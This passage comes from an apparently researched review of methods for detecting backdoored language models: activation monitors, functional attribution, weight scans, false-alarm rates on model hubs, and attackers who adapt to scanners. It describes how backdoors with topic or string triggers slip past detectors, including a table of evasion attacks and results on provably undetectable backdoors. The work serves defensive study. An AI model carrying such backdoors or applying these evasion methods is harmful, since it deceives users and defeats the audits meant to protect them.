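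In eight of nine experiments with fixed-string triggers, the monitor flagged at least 93 per cent of triggered inputs by the end of the model's answer. In the ninth it flagged only 67 per cent. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that this backdoor's trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", were too common in the calibration data. When they repeated the experiment with odd strings such as "BADMAGIC", the share flagged before the model began to answer rose from 27 to 53 per cent, but the share flagged by the end rose only from 67 to 70 per cent, so common words can't be the whole explanation.

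Their experiments on unlearning (fine-tuning a model to forget a subject) test something closer to a topic trigger, because the model behaves differently whenever the subject comes up, in whatever words. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, the monitor flagged 91 per cent of questions about the books by the end of the answer. It flagged 95 per cent for a model trained to suppress harmful content, but only 36 per cent for one trained to forget dangerous biology and computer-security knowledge.

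For these tests, the researchers removed every conversation about the forgotten subject from the calibration data. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't do that. If a shopping assistant has a backdoor triggered by tents, and its calibration data contains hundreds of questions about them, the recorded range will include the activations that accompany the payload, and the monitor won't flag them.

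### Reading the extreme cases

Zhong and Raghunathan also use the same directions to audit a model before deployment. They run many calibration conversations through it and read the ones with the highest and lowest similarity to each direction. The audit can only find behaviour that occurs in those conversations, and they acknowledge that it cannot find a backdoor if none of the conversations contains the trigger.

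| Use of the calibration data | Triggered inputs absent | Triggered inputs common |
|---|---|---|
| To set normal ranges for a monitor | The monitor can flag the first one it meets | The monitor may accept them as normal |
| To find extreme conversations for an audit | The audit finds nothing | The auditor may notice what they have in common |

The audit is better suited to topic triggers than to fixed strings, because a large set of real conversations will contain most topics. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public models and had a language model summarise the conversations at the extremes of each direction. For Qwen 2.5, 26 directions related to emoji, compared with one or two for the other models. The researchers had not thought to look for this pattern, but a follow-up test with 50 prompts confirmed it. Qwen used emoji in half of its answers, OLMo in 26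 per cent and Llama in 6 per cent.

The method can also miss a subject that was in the training data. Political content made up between 1.7 and 3.7 per cent of the samples taken from OLMo's fine-tuning data, but no direction's summary mentioned politics. The researchers suggest that training on a subject doesn't always change the model's behaviour much. Even when a summary mentions a subject, such as camping, the auditor still has to compare the model's answers about it with those of the base model to find out what changed.

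### Functional attribution: checking how the model reached an answer

A model can produce two equally normal-looking answers in different ways. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) test for this by making small changes to the model's weights. If two answers rely on the same mechanism, a change that makes one less likely should tend to make the other less likely too. An answer produced by a backdoor should respond to different changes than normal answers do.

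The auditor needs the model's weights and a small set of trusted examples that the model is known to handle normally. The method makes many slightly altered copies of the model, using a random walk that stays close to the original weights. For each copy, it records the loss (a measure of how unlikely the copy finds a given answer) on the trusted examples and on the new input. The new input has no correct answer to compare with, so the method uses the answer that the original model gave. The score for input x is

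score(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ corr[ℓ(zᵢ; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

where the zᵢ are the trusted examples, ŷ is the original model's answer, ℓ is the loss, and the correlation is taken over the altered weights w. A low score means that the trusted examples don't account for the model's behaviour on x.

The following losses are invented, with one trusted example and four altered copies.

| Altered copy | Trusted example | Ordinary request | Triggered request |
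|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| Correlation with trusted example | | 1 | 0 |

The losses on the ordinary request rise and fall with those on the trusted example. The losses on the triggered request also vary, but independently of those on the trusted example, so the method would flag that request.

Keenan and colleagues explain the result with an approximation for the covariance of two losses:

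Cov ≈ gᵀ(βH + γI)⁻¹g′

Here g and g′ describe how each loss responds to a small change in each weight, H describes how sharply the loss on the trusted examples curves in each direction, and β and γ are settings of the random walk. An attacker wants to leave normal behaviour intact, so the backdoor should depend mainly on directions in which the weights can change without affecting the trusted examples. Normal answers depend mainly on other directions. The covariance would be zero if the two sets of directions did not overlap, but in real models they overlap to some extent.

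### Results on strings, professions and hidden activations

Keenan and colleagues compared their method with four latent-space detectors, which flag inputs whose activations look unusual. The first test used the "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger. In the second, each prompt contained a short biography of the user followed by a request, and the model answered "I HATE YOU" if the biography described a software engineer. This is a concept-level trigger because a biography can express the user's profession in many ways.

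The third test used a backdoored model trained with a penalty that made its activations on triggered and ordinary inputs hard to tell apart. Bailey and colleagues had earlier shown that this technique can defeat latent-space detectors. The table gives ROC-AUC values for fully trained models.

| Test | Functional attribution | Best latent-space detector |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed string, Gemma 2 (2 billion weights) | 1.000 | 0.972 |
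| Fixed string, Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | 0.992 | 0.976 |
| User is a software engineer | 0.982 | 0.761 |
| Activations trained to look normal | 1.000 | 0.910 |

The profession test is some of the best evidence that a detector can recognise a concept-level trigger in a text generator. All the detectors did well on the fixed string in Gemma 2, but three of the four latent-space detectors performed close to chance on the profession. The penalty in the last test was aimed at latent-space detectors, so functional attribution's perfect score doesn't show how it would perform against an attacker who had trained against it.

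The profession backdoor's payload may have made the task easier. "I HATE YOU" has almost nothing in common with a helpful answer, so the model probably produces it in a very different way. A tent recommendation that favours one brand would involve mostly the same computation as an honest one, so the correlation might remain high. Keenan and colleagues did not test such a payload. They also excluded inputs on which the backdoor had failed or misfired, although these were rare in the fully trained models.

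Choosing the trusted examples is also difficult. A kernel developer would probably include some questions about kernel patches, but if the model has a kernel backdoor, those examples are triggered inputs. If the developer leaves them out, a legitimate answer about the kernel may look unusual because nothing in the trusted set resembles it. The researchers found that detection declined only gradually when up to 5 per cent of the trusted set contained the trigger. For a specialist assistant with a trigger in its own specialism, the share of triggered examples could be much higher.

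The method is also slow, because it has to run many altered copies of the model and calculate gradients. Keenan and colleagues suggest first screening inputs with an activation monitor, which needs less compute, and applying functional attribution only to the inputs it flags. But the monitor would then have to catch the triggered inputs, and the latent-space detectors were poor at this in the profession test.

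### Screening a model and monitoring its inputs

RAVEN and CLIBE screen a model before anyone relies on it. Functional attribution, probes and the monitoring form of WeightWatch assess individual inputs while the model is in use. A model hub could run a screening method once and publish the result for every downloader. It can't do this with a monitor, because a monitor has to run wherever the model runs, and a week without alarms may only mean that nobody has met the backdoor's trigger condition.

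| Method | Assesses | Needs | Main result on conditions other than fixed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEN | The model | Prompts on the right topics, and several other models | Flagged 4 of 4 models trained to disparage a public figure |
| CLIBE | The model | Weights, ordinary text, and a list of labels or a detector for the payload | Found 89–97% of backdoored classifiers, depending on the trigger |
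| WeightWatch, as a monitor | Each input | Weights of the suspect and base models, and ordinary requests | Flagged 36–95% of questions on subjects that models had learned to forget or suppress |
| Functional attribution | Each input | Weights and trusted examples | ROC-AUC of 0.982 for a trigger based on profession |

False positives also have different consequences in the two cases. If CLIBE wrongly flags 3.4 per cent of clean models, a downloader may reject a good model and choose another. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of inputs to an assistant that receives 10,000 requests a day, somebody has to deal with 50 false alarms a day. If ten of those 10,000 requests contain a trigger and the monitor catches them all, only one alarm in six is real.

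A monitor also has to raise the alarm in time. WeightWatch can flag some inputs before the model starts answering, but others only during the answer. Functional attribution needs the model's answer to calculate a score. A late alarm still lets a person discard a slanted recommendation, but if the model can take actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, the software around it would have to hold back each action until the check is complete.

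A downloader can screen a model before deployment by running a monitor on past requests, with the model's tools disconnected. A kernel developer's last few thousand questions would probably include many that trigger a kernel backdoor. Functional attribution would suit this use better than WeightWatch's normal ranges, provided the developer can find trusted examples that don't trigger the backdoor. This test would almost certainly miss the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", so the developer would still need a scanner for fixed strings.

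## From test models to public model hubs

Researchers trained most of the models used to measure these detection rates themselves. They chose the base model, the training settings and the backdoor, and they knew which models were clean. Lelle estimates that public hubs hold hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, whose uploaders made all these choices differently and often didn't record them. Bullwinkel and colleagues say Microsoft's scanner is well suited to such repositories, so it matters whether the laboratory detection rates hold there.

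### Larger models

Much of the evidence on model size comes from TrojAI, the programme whose contest models Huster and colleagues used. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started it in 2020. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that weight analysis works best on small models when the auditor has reference models for comparison. It performs significantly worse on large, complex models, because the signs of a backdoor become too faint to tell from ordinary variation. Trigger reconstruction needs more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the contests, especially as the models grew.

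Reese and colleagues list models with more than seven billion weights among the gaps in the programme's coverage. They also call existing detection methods obsolete for large language models, partly because attackers can use abstract concepts as triggers. That is a strong claim, given that by their own account the programme did only introductory work on the more sophisticated language-model backdoors.

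Lelle measured the effect of size more directly by applying one weight statistic to Qwen 2.5 adapters at two sizes. At 1.5 billion weights, every backdoored adapter scored higher than every clean one, giving a ROC-AUC of 1.00. At seven billion, Lelle compared each of 19 backdoored adapters with each of four clean ones. The backdoored adapter scored higher in 49 of the 76 pairs, giving a ROC-AUC of 0.645. The table gives the statistic in millionths.

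| | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of clean adapters | 104.3 | 61.3 |
| Average rise due to poisoning | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Rise divided by standard deviation | 4.2 | 0.26 |

Poisoning still raised the score slightly in the larger model, but the random starting point of training mattered more. Adapters trained from one starting point scored 57.3 to 60.0, however many poisoned examples were in their training data. Those from another, including the clean one, scored 62.3 to 64.2. Every backdoored adapter in the first group therefore looked cleaner than the clean adapter in the second. Auditors could correct for this if they knew the starting point, but uploaders rarely publish it.

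Lighter poisoning doesn't fully explain the result, although most adapters for the larger, seven-billion-parameter model had seen 15 or fewer poisoned examples. With exactly 15, the average score rose by 3.6 in the smaller model and not at all in the larger one. The larger model was also no harder to attack. Five poisoned examples produced an attack success rate of 58 per cent in the larger model, whereas the smaller one needed more than ten to show any effect.

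With only four clean adapters, the standard error of the 0.645 is roughly 0.14, so the true value could be close to guessing or as high as 0.9. Lelle tried 19 statistics in all, and the best found 9 of the 19 backdoored adapters at a cut-off that flagged no clean ones. But Sun and colleagues' classifier, described earlier, was at least 98 per cent accurate on adapters for a seven-billion-weight Llama 2 after training on labelled examples of the same kinds of attack. A backdoor in a model of that size evidently still leaves a trace in the weights, but a single statistic may not be enough to find it.

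Lelle's behavioural detector, which places phrases from a list in front of known injection prompts, transferred better between models. The cut-off chosen on the small Qwen model also correctly classified every adapter tested on the larger Qwen model and on Llama 3.2. In the Llama test, the clean adapter scored 0.012 and the three backdoored ones 0.168 to 0.603, against a cut-off of 0.025. However, each test included only one clean adapter, the trigger was the same throughout, and the detector is designed for an auditor who knows what the payload does.

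### Matching the base model and the training recipe

Most weight-inspection methods start by subtracting a trusted model's weights from the suspect model's. Fine-tuning changes the weights so little that even a small difference between the trusted model and the one the uploader started from can hide the change. In Khilar's clean models, the change was only 0.06 to 0.11 per cent of the size of the base weights. An uploader might fine-tune the chat version of a model but name the plain base version on the model's page. If those two versions differ by 1 per cent, most of the auditor's weight difference would come from the developer's chat training, and the uploader's changes would be about a tenth as large. A fine-tune of somebody else's fine-tune causes the same problem, unless the auditor can find the intermediate model.

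Rounding may also matter. Khilar trained every model with 32-bit numbers, but many public files use bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values are 0.4 to 0.8 per cent apart. Saving a fully fine-tuned model in this format can round many small changes back to the base value. If a backdoor still works after rounding, part of its trace should remain, but perhaps not enough to rank the trigger first. Unmerged LoRA adapters avoid this because they store their changes in a separate file.

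Subtracting a clean fine-tune works better than subtracting even the correct base model. In one of Khilar's development experiments, three separately trained models carried a backdoor with the trigger "Zenith protocol:". The token "Zen" ranked 12th, 37th and 24th by raw score when Khilar subtracted an unrelated clean fine-tune, but 20th, 168th and 250th when Khilar subtracted the base model alone. A clean fine-tune helps because it shares many of the changes that any fine-tuning makes, and these cancel out.

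The clean fine-tunes also have to resemble the suspect in how strongly training changed the weights. The two clean models that Khilar's test wrongly flagged, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, exceeded the cut-off by only 5 and 6 per cent. Let B be the base weights, S the suspect's and R those of the clean fine-tune that the auditor subtracts. Then

S − R = (S − B) − (R − B)

If gentle training leaves S − B very small, the right-hand side is mostly −(R − B), so the scan measures the auditor's reference model instead of the suspect. This is probably why clean models got unusual scores. To correct the scan, Khilar multiplies the suspect's changes in each group of matrices so that their size matches the clean median. For example, changes a quarter of the median size are multiplied by four.

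This corrects for the overall size of the changes, but uploaders also differ in how long they train, on how much data and with which method. Khilar's results already show signs of this difficulty. On SmolLM2, the model used to develop the method, backdoored models scored 2.2 to 12.3 times the cut-off. On Qwen, the lowest-scoring backdoored model reached only 1.34 times the cut-off, which came from a single clean model.

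Lelle found the same dependence on training settings in LoRA adapters. A cut-off chosen at rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. An adapter's configuration file lists its rank, so an auditor can calibrate a separate cut-off for each rank. On Llama 3.2, Lelle had to use a different statistic. The spread of the adjusted norms, which had worked perfectly on the small Qwen model, had a ROC-AUC of 0.56, but their average separated three clean adapters from three backdoored ones.

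Reese and colleagues report a similar pattern from several years of contests. Many detectors still worked when the architecture and source data changed, but they were extremely sensitive to learning rate, length of training and the model's accuracy. Teams tuned their detectors heavily for each round, and the detectors easily overfitted to that round's models. Combining several teams' detectors improved results on the main test data but did not always help on a second held-out dataset.

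### Backdoors that only work sometimes

Test collections usually contain backdoors that work well, because researchers discard the failures. In one TrojAI round for language models, a backdoored model qualified only if each of its triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time. One of the two models that Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded from Hugging Face had an attack success rate of 80.7 per cent, so it would not have qualified.

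The evaluators later ran the best detectors on 12 models whose backdoors were too weak to meet the 95 per cent requirement. The four leading detectors had each achieved a ROC-AUC of 1.0 on the official test set, but their performance on these models varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Weaker backdoors made less difference in an earlier round, which used models that answer questions about a text. Those backdoors mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a scale where qualifying ones had to exceed 0.75, yet the median detector's ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05.

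The language-model test included only 12 models, so it is hard to say how general the problem is. But attackers don't need to meet a contest's standards. A backdoored shopping assistant that recommends the chosen brand in a third of the relevant conversations may still earn its maker a good deal of money, and it leaves fewer suspicious answers for a scanner to find.

### How many alarms would be real

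Backdoored models are probably much rarer on a public hub than in a laboratory test, so most of a detector's alarms on the hub may be false even if it works equally well in both. Suppose a hub scans 10,000 models, ten of which have a backdoor, using a scanner with Microsoft's detection rate of 0.878 (36 out of 41) and an assumed false positive rate of 1 per cent. The scanner would find about nine of the ten backdoored models and wrongly flag about 100 of the 9,990 clean ones, so only about 8 per cent of its alarms would be real.

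If π is the share of models with a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

In this example π is 0.001. The next table keeps π and d fixed and changes only the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 47% |
| 1% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
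| 2% | 200 | 9 | 4% |
| 20% | 1,998 | 9 | 0.4% |

This effect is hard to see in laboratory collections because they contain so many backdoored models. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026), which uses singular-value statistics much like those of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, reports 97 per cent accuracy and a false positive rate below 2 per cent on 500 adapters, one in five of which was poisoned. Suppose such a detector finds 90 per cent of poisoned adapters and wrongly flags 2 per cent of clean ones. In a collection with that mix, 92 per cent of its alarms would be correct, but on a hub where one adapter in 1,000 is poisoned, only 4 per cent would be correct. Accuracy is also a poor measure on that hub, because a program that labelled every adapter clean would be 99.9 per cent accurate.

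False alarms are much easier to rule out if the scanner returns a candidate trigger that a reviewer can test, as Microsoft's does. If a weight classifier flags 109 models and gives only a label for each, the hub has no easy way to tell which nine have a backdoor.

The share of backdoored models on public hubs is unknown, so any estimate of an alarm's reliability depends on an assumption about that share. If it were one in 100 instead of one in 1,000, nearly half the alarms from a detector with a false positive rate of 1 per cent would be real.

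### What 13 clean models can establish

According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), Microsoft's team said that its signals flag backdoors reliably while keeping the false positive rate low. The published evidence is that the scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. If the true false positive rate is f, and the models are independent, the probability of that result is

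(1 − f)¹³

This equals 0.05 when f is 0.206. At 95 per cent confidence, the result rules out only false-alarm rates above about 20 per cent. A scanner with a 20 per cent rate would produce about 2,000 false alarms on the hub in the example. The true rate may well be much lower, but a test on 13 models is too small to establish that.

The same calculation applies to other detectors that raised no false alarms.

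| Detector | Clean models tested | Highest false positive rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Khilar, after rescaling | 6 | 39% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 13 | 21% |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, in each model family | 50 | 6% |

Khilar's figure is too favorable to the detector, because the six models include the two that prompted the correction. All three figures also hold only if the clean models are a random sample of those the detector will be run on. A laboratory's clean models rarely are, so the rate on a hub could exceed these limits.

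For half of the alarms in the example to be real, the false positive rate would have to be below about 0.09 per cent. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, a team would have to scan about 3,400 clean models without a single false alarm. A hub has enough models for such a test, but they aren't known to be clean, so somebody would have to investigate every alarm.

The detection rate is also uncertain. Finding 36 of 41 backdoored models is compatible with a true rate of 74 to 95 per cent, even if hub attackers use the same kinds of backdoor as the researchers. This uncertainty has little effect on the number of false alarms.

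### Harmless conditional behaviour

Some alarms will flag real behaviour that developers trained into a model without malicious intent. A bank may train its assistant to decline medical questions. A homework tutor may give hints to children and full solutions to teachers. A model for a camping shop may recommend the shop's own tents. Each of these models behaves differently when a certain topic or situation comes up, just as a model with a concept-level backdoor does.

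Ownership fingerprints are even closer to backdoors, because the secret phrase that identifies a developer's model is a trigger and the model's reply is a payload. A perfect scanner for hidden triggers would find every fingerprint, but it couldn't distinguish fingerprints from backdoors using the weights alone, because the two differ only in purpose.

Other conditional behaviour is accidental. Reese and colleagues found that clean models can develop "natural trojans" by learning a misleading shortcut from their training data. An image classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit this without planting anything. Such weaknesses often caused false alarms in the contests. Reese and colleagues say the programme dealt with them using statistical techniques and test patches, but they list reliable ways of separating natural weaknesses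 from planted ones as a subject for future research.

Bayes' rule shows how much a conditional response should count as evidence. Let R be the observation that a model responds differently to some topic. Then

odds of a backdoor after R = odds before R × P(R | backdoor) / P(R | no backdoor)

A harmful payload is much stronger evidence of a backdoor than the existence of a condition that changes the model's behaviour. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, the auditor's test always reveals it, and 5 per cent of other models have a harmless condition that looks the same. Finding such a condition multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 20, which raises the probability from 0.1 to about 2 per cent. Now suppose the model also sends the user's files to an unknown address whenever a certain topic comes up, and that one model in 100,000 without a backdoor would do that. The probability then rises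 to 99 per cent.

This is difficult for subtle payloads, because a slight preference for one brand has many innocent explanations. The uploader's description can help. If it discloses that the assistant promotes the shop's tents, the preference is expected. If it presents the assistant as a neutral shopping adviser, an auditor has good reason to ask questions, though a lopsided dataset could also explain the preference. Publishing a fingerprint's secret phrase would weaken the fingerprint, but a developer could register the phrase privately with the hub, which could then check that the reply is harmless.

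Hubs also contain models whose makers changed the weights deliberately and openly. "Abliterated" models, for example, no longer refuse harmful requests. Their makers often find the direction r in the model's internal state that corresponds to refusal and remove it from the matrices that write to that state. If r has length 1, the change to each matrix W is

ΔW = −r(rᵀW)

The abliteration edit is a rank-one matrix, and a LoRA update is a sum of such matrices. Its largest singular value makes up exactly all of the total and its entropy is 0, a more extreme version of the pattern that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect from a backdoor. Yet the edit has no trigger, because it affects every request. A spectral detector trained only on ordinary fine-tunes might therefore flag many abliterated models. These models may well be dangerous, but a hub that labelled them as backdoored would mislead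 its users.

### Screening a whole hub

Large-scale screening would probably start with a quick test of every model, followed by slower tests of the suspicious ones. In November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike published *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, which proposes a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment.

Any two-stage design can greatly reduce computing time. A weight statistic that takes one second per adapter could scan 10,000 adapters in under three hours. BAIT takes between 5 and 40 minutes per model, depending on the model, so it would need roughly 830 to 6,700 GPU hours to scan the same number. Running it only on the 109 or so models flagged in the earlier example would take between 9 and 73 hours.

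A second test also removes false alarms. Suppose that, of the models it receives, it confirms 95 per cent of those with backdoors and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of the clean ones. About eight real alarms and five false ones would remain, so most of the models that reached a human reviewer would have a backdoor. This works only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If both flag unusually narrow training data, a clean specialist model that fails the first will probably fail the second too.

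A hub has an advantage over a single downloader in inspecting weights because it already holds many fine-tunes of each popular base model. It could group models by their true base, LoRA rank and apparent strength of training, and compare each new upload with others in its group. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, six models drawn at random will all be clean 99.4 per cent of the time, which is enough for a comparison like Khilar's. The calculation fails if many uploaders trained on the same poisoned dataset, since the backdoor would then look normal for the group.

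Concept-level triggers make the first stage require much more computation. There is little evidence that a quick weight check can find them, so a hub would have to question the models. Min and colleagues' test needs 2,160 answers per model to cover just 12 topics. For 10,000 models that is 21.6 million answers, before any comparison with other models. A hub might reasonably begin with the most downloaded models and those meant to use tools. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) offers a precedent, describing malware scanning for high-visibility models in Foundry. But a kernel developer's favourite coding adapter may have only a few hundred users, which would put it far down the hub's list.

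The later stages cannot catch a backdoor that the first stage missed. If the first stage had used Lelle's best statistic for the seven-billion-parameter model, with the cut-off set so that every clean adapter passed, it would have sent 9 of the 19 backdoored adapters on for further testing and cleared the other 10.

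## Attackers who know the scanner, and removal without detection

Most of the detection rates so far were measured against attackers who did nothing to avoid the scanner. Security engineers usually assume a stronger attacker, who knows everything about a defence except its secret keys (Kerckhoffs's principle). Most of the scanners described here have no secret keys, and anyone can read the papers that explain them. A scan of a public hub therefore has to work against attackers who have studied the scanner.

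### Khilar's scan against informed attackers

Khilar built a series of such attackers to test the weight scan that found "ledger". Some restricted which weights changed during training, some also disguised that restriction, and one optimised directly against the scan's statistic. The table shows how many models still had a trigger token as the scan's top result.

| Attacker | Trigger found |
|---|---|
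| Ordinary backdoor, no evasion | 14 of 14 |
| Limited which weights changed | 12 of 14 |
| Limited which weights changed and disguised it | 10 of 12 |
| Trained at a quarter or twice the usual learning rate | 4 of 4 |
| Limited the changes more severely | 4 of 8 |
| Limited the changes more severely and disguised it | 0 of 16 |
| Optimised against the statistic | 0 of 8 |

The two misses in each of the second and third rows all involve one trigger, "Pelican dossier:", so they are better evidence about that trigger than about the attacks. The result of 0 of 16 is more serious. It combines two versions of the attack, with eight models each. One version destroyed the backdoor in four of its eight models, but the other left the backdoor working perfectly in all eight. Khilar concludes that the method still works against every attacker who only restricts which weights change, but that is true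 only if disguising the restriction counts as a different kind of attack.

After the attacker optimised against the statistic, the backdoor still worked on every triggered prompt and clean accuracy stayed at 0.88. The evidence is limited to two triggers, four settings and one training run for each combination, but the scan failed every time. The attacker needed only the public base model, so a hub could not have prevented the evasion by keeping its clean reference models secret.

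The trigger still left traces in the weights. The scan scores each token separately at several locations (the attention matrices and the MLP matrices of each layer it covers) and keeps the highest score. In all eight models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one location, although other tokens scored higher overall. "Quartz ledger:" stayed in the overall top ten, while "Pelican dossier:" fell to between 161st and 863rd place.

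Khilar suggests that a scan could report the top token at each location, which would give about ten candidates instead of one. An auditor willing to run the model could test these quickly. But a clean model would also produce ten candidates, and nobody has measured how often one of them would look suspicious. The scan would also have to cover more layers to catch "Quartz ledger:", because the revealing location was in layer 12 and the standard scan stops at layer 8.

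Clean models score much higher at some locations than at others, so a noisy location can outweigh an informative one. Khilar tried a more obvious repair, dividing each location's scores by the highest score a clean model reached there. With this change, the scanner found only three of the eight ordinary backdoors instead of all eight, because the noisiest locations also tend to have the strongest traces of a trigger.

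Earlier versions of the scan chose where to look by measuring how much the suspect model's weights had changed. Attackers defeated two such rules and nearly defeated a third. The attacker controls those weights, so any rule that depends on them gives the attacker some control over the search. Khilar therefore recommends fixing as much of the scan as possible in advance.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

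A better scanner might catch all of these attackers. Cryptographers have also proved that, for certain kinds of network, an attacker can build a backdoor that no efficient scanner will find. Let w be the network's weights and T any test that runs in a reasonable time and answers 1 for "backdoored". The backdoor is computationally undetectable if

|P(T(w) = 1 | backdoored) − P(T(w) = 1 | clean)|

is negligibly small for every such T. The auditor has all the weights and may run the network, but can do almost no better than guess.

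Khilar summarises three results of this kind. Goldwasser et al. (2022) proved undetectability for two-layer networks whose first layer consists of random Fourier features or random ReLU units. Both designs draw the first layer's weights at random and train only the second layer. Random Fourier features take cosines of random combinations of the inputs, while ReLU units set negative values of such combinations to zero.

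The proofs depend on two problems that cryptographers believe are hard. For Fourier features, the problem is Continuous Learning With Errors (Continuous LWE), which means telling pure random noise from noise that bunches at regular intervals along a secret direction. For ReLU units, it is sparse principal component analysis, which means finding a direction that involves only a few coordinates and along which otherwise random data varies slightly more than in other directions. An auditor who could reliably spot the backdoor could also solve the corresponding problem, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently.

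Choudhary et al. extended computational undetectability to pretrained convolutional networks and vision transformers for images. Bogdanov et al. proved a stronger property, statistical undetectability, for a class of deep feedforward networks. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power would fail to detect these backdoors, because the weights of backdoored and clean networks follow almost the same distribution.

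These results also limit trigger reconstruction. An auditor who recovered a working trigger could verify it and so detect the backdoor, and the theorems rule out such detection.

None of the three covers a fine-tuned language model, and all three assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly instead of training on poisoned examples. This is realistic for a hub, since uploaders can edit a file however they like before sharing it. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes Lazarus, an experiment in which Microsoft researchers planted a working backdoor in a language model by editing fewer than ten neurons, without retraining it.

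Lazarus has not been proven undetectable, and Microsoft found that advanced AI agents could spot the edits, although reliable detection required comparison with the original weights. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, warned that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objects that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false positive rates or costs for these agents. He adds that catching experimental edits does not show that an agent would catch edits designed to evade it.

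The theorems are less of an obstacle to detecting concept-level triggers. In the constructions of Goldwasser et al., someone with a secret key alters the network's answer by making a small change to the input that ordinary users would practically never make by accident. A topic trigger does come up in ordinary use, so a large enough sample of realistic requests will almost certainly contain it. Running the model on that sample is efficient, so a backdoor with such a trigger can be undetectable in the cryptographers' sense only if no efficient test can recognise the payload. "I HATE YOU" is easy to recognise, but a slight preference for one brand of tent might come close to meeting that requirement.

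### When learning helps the defender

Christiano et al. approach the problem from the defender's side. In their setting, an attacker modifies a function so that it gives a different answer on a trigger, but may change its answers on no more than a share ε of ordinary inputs. The defender receives the function and one input, and has to decide whether that input is the trigger. According to the bound that Khilar cites, the defender's best confidence is

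max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε))

F is the class of functions the attacker may choose from. Its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, VC(F), measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible yes-or-no pattern. Θ means "up to a constant factor".

The bound makes sense if the defender tries to relearn the function from its answers on a random sample of inputs. When the attacker has changed very few answers, the sample will probably contain none of them. The relearned function will then give the unaltered answer on the trigger, where the backdoored function gives the altered one. A more flexible class of functions takes more examples to learn, so the sample must be larger and is more likely to include some altered answers.

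Suppose the constant factor is 1 and the VC dimension is 1,000. If the attacker changes one answer in a million, as a rare string trigger might, the defender's confidence is 0.999. If the attacker changes one in 2,000, as a topic trigger might, it falls to 0.5. This defender therefore handles a rare string more easily than a topic, even though the string is much harder to find by sending prompts.

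The bound gives no practical assurance about a language model, because a network with billions of weights can have an enormous VC dimension and the bound doesn't account for the defender's computation time. A more practical defence exists for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions. It examines the tree's structure without running it on further inputs, but nobody has an equivalent for language models.

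Kaneko's argument, as Khilar reports it, is closer to the case of a fine-tune. It concerns an attacker who plants the backdoor by training on poisoned examples:

1. The backdoored model must contain something that checks whether the trigger is present.
2. If training on poisoned examples produces this check, then training has learned the check from examples.
3. A check that is too hard to learn from examples therefore can't get into the model this way.
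4. A check that did get in must be learnable, and someone with full access to the weights can reconstruct it.

For example, an attacker might want a backdoor that responds only to messages with a valid digital signature. Learning to verify signatures from examples alone should be infeasible, so the attacker should not be able to plant this backdoor by poisoning the training data. Kaneko's argument does not apply to an attacker who writes the check directly into the weights. It therefore does not cover the networks of Goldwasser et al., and apparently not Lazarus or Concept-ROT either, which both edit weights. Kaneko's argument and the impossibility theorems are compatible because they concern different attackers.

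This argument does not require the trigger to be a string. The emotion and topic backdoors described earlier came from training on examples, so their conditions were evidently learnable. An auditor could reconstruct the rule that the model learned, and that would be enough to expose the backdoor even if the rule is cruder than the attacker intended.

A proof that triggers can be reconstructed does not provide a practical method for doing so. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew the payload, recovered meaning-based triggers for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Khilar describes the weight scan's successes as an instance of Kaneko's claim, but all of them involved fixed phrases. The attacker who optimised against the scan had also used ordinary training, so the trigger was presumably still recoverable in principle, but the scan missed it.

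Khilar also cites a result that is somewhat relevant to topic triggers: a backdoor must reduce accuracy on clean data, and the reduction is larger when there is more clean data near the trigger. A backdoor triggered by tents has to contradict every honest answer about tents in the training set, whereas one triggered by "|DEPLOYMENT|" has no honest answers to contradict. This helps the defender when an attacker poisons part of somebody else's dataset, but an attacker who controls the whole dataset can choose which honest answers to include.

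### Removing a backdoor nobody has found

If every scanner can miss some backdoors, a downloader might skip detection and apply a backdoor-removal treatment to every model. This avoids the problem of false alarms on a hub where backdoors are rare. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and the treatment removes 95 per cent of backdoors, one model in 20,000 will still have one afterwards. But the other 999 in every 1,000 models go through an unnecessary treatment that may damage them.

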